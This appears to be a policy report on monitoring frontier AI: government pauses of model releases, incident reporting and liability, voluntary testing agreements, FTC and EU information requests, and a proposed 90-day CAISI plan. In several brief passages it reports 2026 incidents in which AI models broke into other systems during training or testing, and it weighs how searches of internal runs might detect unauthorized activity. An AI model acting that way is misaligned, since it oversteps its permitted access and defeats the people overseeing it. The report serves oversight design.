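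The government allowed selected American organizations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither Anthropic nor the government said what it had changed in the model. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, objects that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently even though it had similar capabilities. It also raises the question of whether the government's broken relationship with Anthropic influenced the decision.

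The directive shows that a government that already has the legal power can take a model away from customers within hours. Restoring access took more than two weeks, probably in part because nobody had agreed beforehand what Anthropic would need to fix. A trigger could have specified how an outside tester should confirm the weakness and which repairs would end the restriction. It could also have required a narrower response. Fable already passed some cybersecurity and biology questions to the older Opus 4.8, so passing all cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 might have been enough while Anthropic repaired the safeguards.

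Officials then intervened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim attributes the decision to two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He welcomes the government's willingness to act but criticizes the lack of any defined standard for a safe release. The release was delayed partly because the government had not finished building its system for testing models.

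Holding back a release can give testers time sooner than a legislature could. Approving customers individually may keep a dangerous tool away from people likely to misuse it. But someone has to decide on each customer, and the approvals reveal little about whether the model is safe for everyone else unless somebody tests it in the meantime. OpenAI complied but warned that this sort of oversight "should not become the long-term default." A published test could take longer to prepare the first time but be much quicker for later models.

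Both interventions depended on officials who could act quickly, and neither set a standard for other developers to follow. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause a model's deployment. Congress could build this procedure partly from existing institutions, since the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the office that administers export controls.

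### Candor and liability

An agency can respond well only if developers are frank about what went wrong, but developers must weigh the legal risk that Hoefer described. In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The same week, the state released its recommendation that companies report more incidents. The lawsuit gives other developers' lawyers one more reason to advise reporting as little as the law allows.

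*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, after cyberattacks, companies and their insurers may prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and how they hide the findings of technical investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Other companies then can't learn from the attack.

The three states with AI reporting laws keep the reports confidential, which protects trade secrets and keeps details of weak safeguards away from attackers. Confidentiality gives developers only limited protection in court. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to meet its reporting duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But people injured by a model may still be able to sue under ordinary law, and an exemption from public records requests doesn't normally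 stop a court from ordering the company to produce its own copy of a report. Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether the agency that receives the reports did anything useful.

Full publication would solve that problem and let researchers, hosts and victims compare cases. It would also show attackers which safeguards had failed and encourage companies to write vague reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would see standard categories, each broad enough to contain several incidents, while a court or an investigator trying to reproduce a failure could see more. Even broad categories might identify a company, though, as might the states' yearly summaries.

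Limited immunity addresses the fear of punishment more directly. It can work alongside compulsory reporting, as it does in aviation. An EU regulation requires reports of certain safety events but protects the people who file them and removes their names. US pilots have similar protection for voluntary reports. The comparison is weaker for companies, because a pilot may fear losing a career over one honest mistake, whereas Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round before the June directive and could afford to compensate people it harmed.

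Immunity is easiest to justify for near-misses, since they usually have no victim who would lose compensation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose them. For incidents that injure people, a legislature could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them obtain logs and question witnesses. Similarly, US law bars plaintiffs seeking damages after a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but lets them use the facts its investigators collected.

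The protection must still leave the agency able to act. Read literally, the immunity in Moran's federal bill could prevent the agency from ordering even a short pause in response to a report. A better rule would let the agency use reports to stop ongoing danger but not to impose fines for a promptly reported near-miss. A developer should lose immunity if it conceals important facts or fails to fix a fault it has reported. Otherwise, it could report the same fault every month and never face a penalty.

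## Which proposals could start now, and under what powers

Immunity for near-misses and pauses with agreed triggers would both need new laws. But governments can already get a lot of information through voluntary agreements, their own purchases and existing legal powers. These routes differ in how quickly they produce data and how easy they are to shut down.

### Voluntary testing agreements

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. The developer provides a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what it is capable of, and CAISI gives feedback on the results. The agreements cover models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

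Agreements are quick to make because the two sides only have to settle on a text, which they can change later. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI could use the next renegotiation to ask for notice of new model versions. But the arrangement is fragile because CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI also lost a director after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his past ties to Anthropic.

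In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a broader voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. The order allows a 30-day review, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and is milder than a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it.

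Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not determine which models it covered. He calls the framework a de facto licensing system, although the executive order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Officials may be learning a lot from the framework, but outsiders can't tell whether developers are following it.

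### The White House accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with the White House. Kumari's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of oversight that each company promises: technical controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor, and a board committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor. The controls cover training as well as deployment, and companies are supposed to make sure their models do not break into other systems. The accord therefore applies to the stages at which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

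The accord had no dates until the companies agreed on some with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company will form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to have" the board committee meet by that date, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

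None of these deadlines requires a company to send the government anything. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish and no common auditor or method. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both host models for many businesses. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so a company that withdrew would break no law, though Trump has called the commitments "morally binding".

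The timing is also awkward because an auditor hired on 31 December will have had about a month to investigate when the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations on oversight are due, around 1 February.

### Government purchasing terms

A government agency that buys AI can write monitoring into the contract. For example, the contract could require the vendor to report incidents within 72 hours, give notice of every new model version and keep agents' logs for a year. This needs no new statute. Agencies often buy from hosts and application providers, so the requirements can reach them as well as developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI already works on evaluating AI systems with the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies.

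Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that technology firms offered the White House safety ideas in August to keep getting federal contracts. New terms can take effect with the next contract, or sooner if the vendor agrees to amend the existing one. This would probably take a few months, though there is no good record of how long such changes have taken for AI.

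A contract covers only what the government buys, so an agency would learn about faults in its own chatbot but not about a teenager's conversations with the consumer version, unless the clause extended to incidents affecting other customers. The government can also use its purchasing power to demand weaker safeguards. In March the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian". Any monitoring terms in a contract would also end if the agency stopped buying from the company, and officials planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months.

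### Special-report orders from the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer detailed questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–0 to use this power on seven companies with consumer chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The FTC (2025) asked how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment", especially on children.

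An order like this is the closest thing the United States has to a compulsory quarterly return, and the agency can use it to ask about testing as well as released products. Companies typically get about 45 days to reply, so the agency can have answers within two or three months, but the public waits much longer. The FTC sent orders about investments in AI companies in January 2024 and published its report a year later. Its study of social media companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from its chatbot study yet.

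The FTC's power is permanent, but its use depends on who runs the agency. By April 2026 the five-member commission was down to two members. Andrew Ferguson, then its chairman, told senators that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*. Ferguson is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. By the end of September the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and was preparing to request documents and executives' testimony, according to Slashdot's summary, *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026).

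For routine monitoring, a section 6(b) study of every large developer would be more useful than an investigation of one company. An investigation can go deeper, but it leads the company's lawyers to prepare for a case, and its findings may stay secret for years.

### The European Commission's requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but this is probably a mistake, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August.

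The Commission sent one set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models once they are on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation. It sent a second set, about copyright and training data, to a larger group.

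A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores it or sends a misleading answer, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Recipients do not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, but Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as binding.

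This is the strongest of the existing routes and the hardest to undo, since removing the power would require amending the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Act more than five years before August 2026, so the route seems fast only when counted from that date. The AI Office may also struggle to use the information it receives. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the number who work on AI safety, and those 40 people must read the answers, test models and handle incident reports.

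### The reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

The United States briefly had its own compulsory reporting rule. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct and survey industries important to national defense. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. They also had to report plans to train such a model, so officials could learn about it before it was built.

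In late January 2024, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. That September, the department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have declared any qualifying training it planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Officials estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies.

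Mondaq notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The department never finished the rule. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation.

The Defense Production Act remained law after the order ended, so a president could try again. However, most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years, and critics had argued that a permanent quarterly duty stretched a law meant for surveys of the defense industry. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because an agency normally needs another rulemaking to repeal one. The department took more than ten months to produce a draft, which left too little time to finish the rule before the election brought in a new administration.

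### The ten-person rule

US agencies face another obstacle, even when answering is voluntary. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", a term that includes companies. The agency must first publish its plan and take comments for 60 days. It then submits the plan to the budget office, which must allow 30 days for more comments and decide within 60 days. Even if drafting took no time, approval would arrive 90 to 120 days after the first notice. Agencies usually allow six to nine months.

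A request to seven developers seems to be exempt because it goes to fewer than ten persons, but there are two complications. The first is that government regulations presume a request involves ten or more persons if it goes to "all or a substantial majority" of an industry. That presumption could apply to seven frontier developers, since they might make up nearly all of their market, whereas the FTC's seven chatbot companies were a small part of a crowded one.

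An agency could argue against applying this presumption. If there are 15 frontier developers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate allowed, then seven is less than half. If there are only eight or nine, the whole industry has fewer than ten members, which seems a good reason to set the presumption aside. The argument would be hardest to make if there were ten or eleven developers.

How the regulations count companies may be a bigger problem. They count separately incorporated subsidiaries, as well as any independent company to which a recipient is likely to pass the questions. (The FTC's seven included both Meta and its subsidiary Instagram.) If Google DeepMind and xAI counted separately from their owners, seven companies would become nine. If one of them had to ask Amazon for its token counts, the total would reach ten. So a short request about developers' own test runs may well stay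 below ten, but a full quarterly return would not, because it needs figures from hosts and application providers.

If an agency gets this wrong, the Act protects companies from penalties for not answering. That matters little for a voluntary request, but a company could use it to resist a compulsory one. The safest course is to ask the budget office in advance and simultaneously apply for emergency approval, which skips the usual comment periods and lasts up to 180 days. NHTSA's crash-reporting order began with an emergency approval.

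Some measures avoid the problem. The regulations exempt facts that an agency's staff observe directly, which should cover testing a chatbot. The Act also exempts investigations of particular companies and does not bind state agencies or the European Commission.

### The measures compared

The table applies the four tests of an implementable proposal to the main measures. Figures marked "documented" come from a real program or study. The others are estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

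| Measure | Legal power | Technique | Cost | Time to first data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of severe incidents | In force in California and the EU, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Ready | $2.4 million a year in labor for car crashes (NHTSA's estimate) | 14 days for car crashes (documented) | Narrow definitions, and the developer must notice first |
| Near-miss reports | Voluntary now, while a general duty needs a statute | Ready for listed events, such as stolen weights | About two hours per report, if similar to car crashes (estimate) | 1 to 2 months (estimate) | Companies judge their own conduct |
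| Quarterly return on use and misuse | FTC order or voluntary request for a few firms, statute for all | Ready for volume and purpose, but not for tool use | $48.81 to summarize 100,000 conversations (documented), plus staff to review alarms | 2 to 4 months for a few firms (estimate) | Firms produce and classify every figure |
| Searches of test and training records | Commission request, FTC order or agreement | Ready | No good figure | 1 day for Anthropic's own first search (documented), 1 to 3 months for an agency (estimate) | Finds only what the developer looks for |
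| Scheduled outside tests | None for the API, company permission for many consumer products | Ready | About $44,800, including credits, for 12 models over four months (documented) | 1 to 2 weeks (estimate) | Usually misses unreleased models |
| Reports from users and researchers | None to open a form, statute for lasting protection of researchers | Ready | Two or three staff to begin with (estimate) | 1 to 2 months (estimate) | Numbers depend on publicity |
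| Register and change notices | New York's company register from January 2027, purchasing terms or statute for model versions | Ready | Small, if release software writes the notices (estimate) | 1 to 3 months (estimate) | Identifies a model without showing what it did |
| Agent logs and identifiers | Purchasing terms now, statute for general use | Logs and signatures ready, delegation between companies immature | No good figure | 3 to 6 months under new contracts (estimate) | Criminals can omit them |

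Outside tests are the easiest to start because they need little cooperation and cost very little, but they would not have caught the break-ins of 2026. Searches of test records would have had the best chance. Access to those records is a bigger problem than the search technique, because only the developer holds them. An agency that can afford only two measures should probably choose these two, since each can catch problems the other misses.

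Incident reporting will work less well for AI than the table suggests. Carmakers were already hearing about crashes, but the states define incidents so narrowly that their offices may wait years for a first report.

### Ninety days at CAISI

Suppose CAISI starts on 4 January 2027, just after the accord's first deadline, and wants to get as much as it can without a new law. It approaches the six companies that signed the accord, plus Microsoft. All seven have a consumer chatbot except Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

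| Days | What CAISI does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Asks the budget office whether seven companies count as ten, applies for emergency approval, and gets the names of each company's auditor and a safety engineer | The budget office takes weeks to reply |
| 8 to 21 | Tests the six chatbots twice in quick succession on 1,140 requests for help with hacking, to measure the noise | Companies' own misuse detectors ban the testers' accounts |
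| 22 to 55 | Asks each company for a list of its model versions, its misuse figures, and its internal runs with possible internet access during the last quarter of 2026 | Companies define a "run" differently, or decline |
| 56 to 75 | Repeats the chatbot test, and has each company's detectors process planted examples of misuse | A new version appears halfway through a test |
| 76 to 90 | Runs a final test and publishes a summary that names the companies that answered | Companies object that the summary reveals secrets |

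The four rounds of testing would produce 27,360 answers. Grading them by hand at two minutes each would take 912 hours, nearly full-time work for two people over the 90 days. Software could do most of the grading if people checked a sample.

By day 90, CAISI would know which versions of the main American models were on sale and when they had changed. It would have failure rates for six chatbots on one kind of request, precise enough to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%. It would also know which companies had searched their test records and how many planted examples each company's detectors had caught, which nobody outside the companies knows today.

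CAISI would need to read the answers about internal runs carefully. Suppose a developer reports that it had 200,000 runs with possible internet access, searched 10,000 of them and found no unauthorized activity. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean up to 57 undiscovered cases among the 190,000 unsearched runs. Even that limit assumes that the developer chose the runs at random and that its search missed nothing. The result would reveal much less if the developer had searched only the runs least likely to involve unauthorized activity, so CAISI should ask how it chose them.

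CAISI still would not know how businesses use models through hosts such as Amazon, because finding out would require the full return and normal approval. It also would not see open-weight models on private machines or most Chinese developers. The tests would not show how many people had acted on a dangerous answer. With only about two months between the first and last tests, CAISI could say that one product had changed, but not whether safety was improving in general.

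CAISI also could not require anyone to fix the problems it found. If a company's detectors caught only a third of the planted examples, CAISI could tell the company, its auditor and the public, and perhaps warn agencies that buy the product. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations would be due on day 29, when CAISI would have little more than the first round of chatbot results. If the Force wanted to use evidence from developers' test records, it would have to revise its recommendations later.

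### Would quick monitoring replace binding rules?

Voluntary monitoring may replace law instead of preparing for it, which is a more serious objection than cost or paperwork. Politicians who can point to a signed accord feel less pressure to pass a bill, and companies can offer just enough to keep that pressure low. An agency that depends on the companies' goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the White House accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

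Evidence for this worry comes from Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety program, which had no real penalties for members that did little. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The unpublished testing framework raises a related concern. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations complained that Congress could not draw on the framework in writing a law because it had not been given full access to it.

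Information has so far increased the demand for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their 2026 incidents without being legally required to. Within months, California officials had recommended stricter reporting and the Super Intelligence Force was considering a federal reporting duty. According to MeriTalk, the Force's head said its approach builds on the accord. California, New York and Illinois all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, even though that order was revoked.

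The FRONTIER Act is still in committee and CIRCIA's rule is unfinished, so refusing voluntary data would probably mean having no federal data for several years. If Congress were ready to pass a good reporting law next month, a voluntary scheme could be a harmful distraction.

The objection is largely right if a voluntary scheme is secret, or if companies get something permanent in return, such as a ban on state laws. The public then gives up binding rules and cannot see what it got for them. An agency can reduce this danger by publishing which companies answered, what they refused to provide and which definitions did not work, so that legislators can use the results.

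The threat of compulsion would also help. CAISI could announce at the start that it will give the FTC the names of companies that don't answer, and the FTC could then send those companies special-report orders. Seven orders would probably avoid the ten-person rule if the FTC asked only about each company's own records. The commissioners would have to be willing to vote for the orders, and the companies would have to believe the commissioners would do so.
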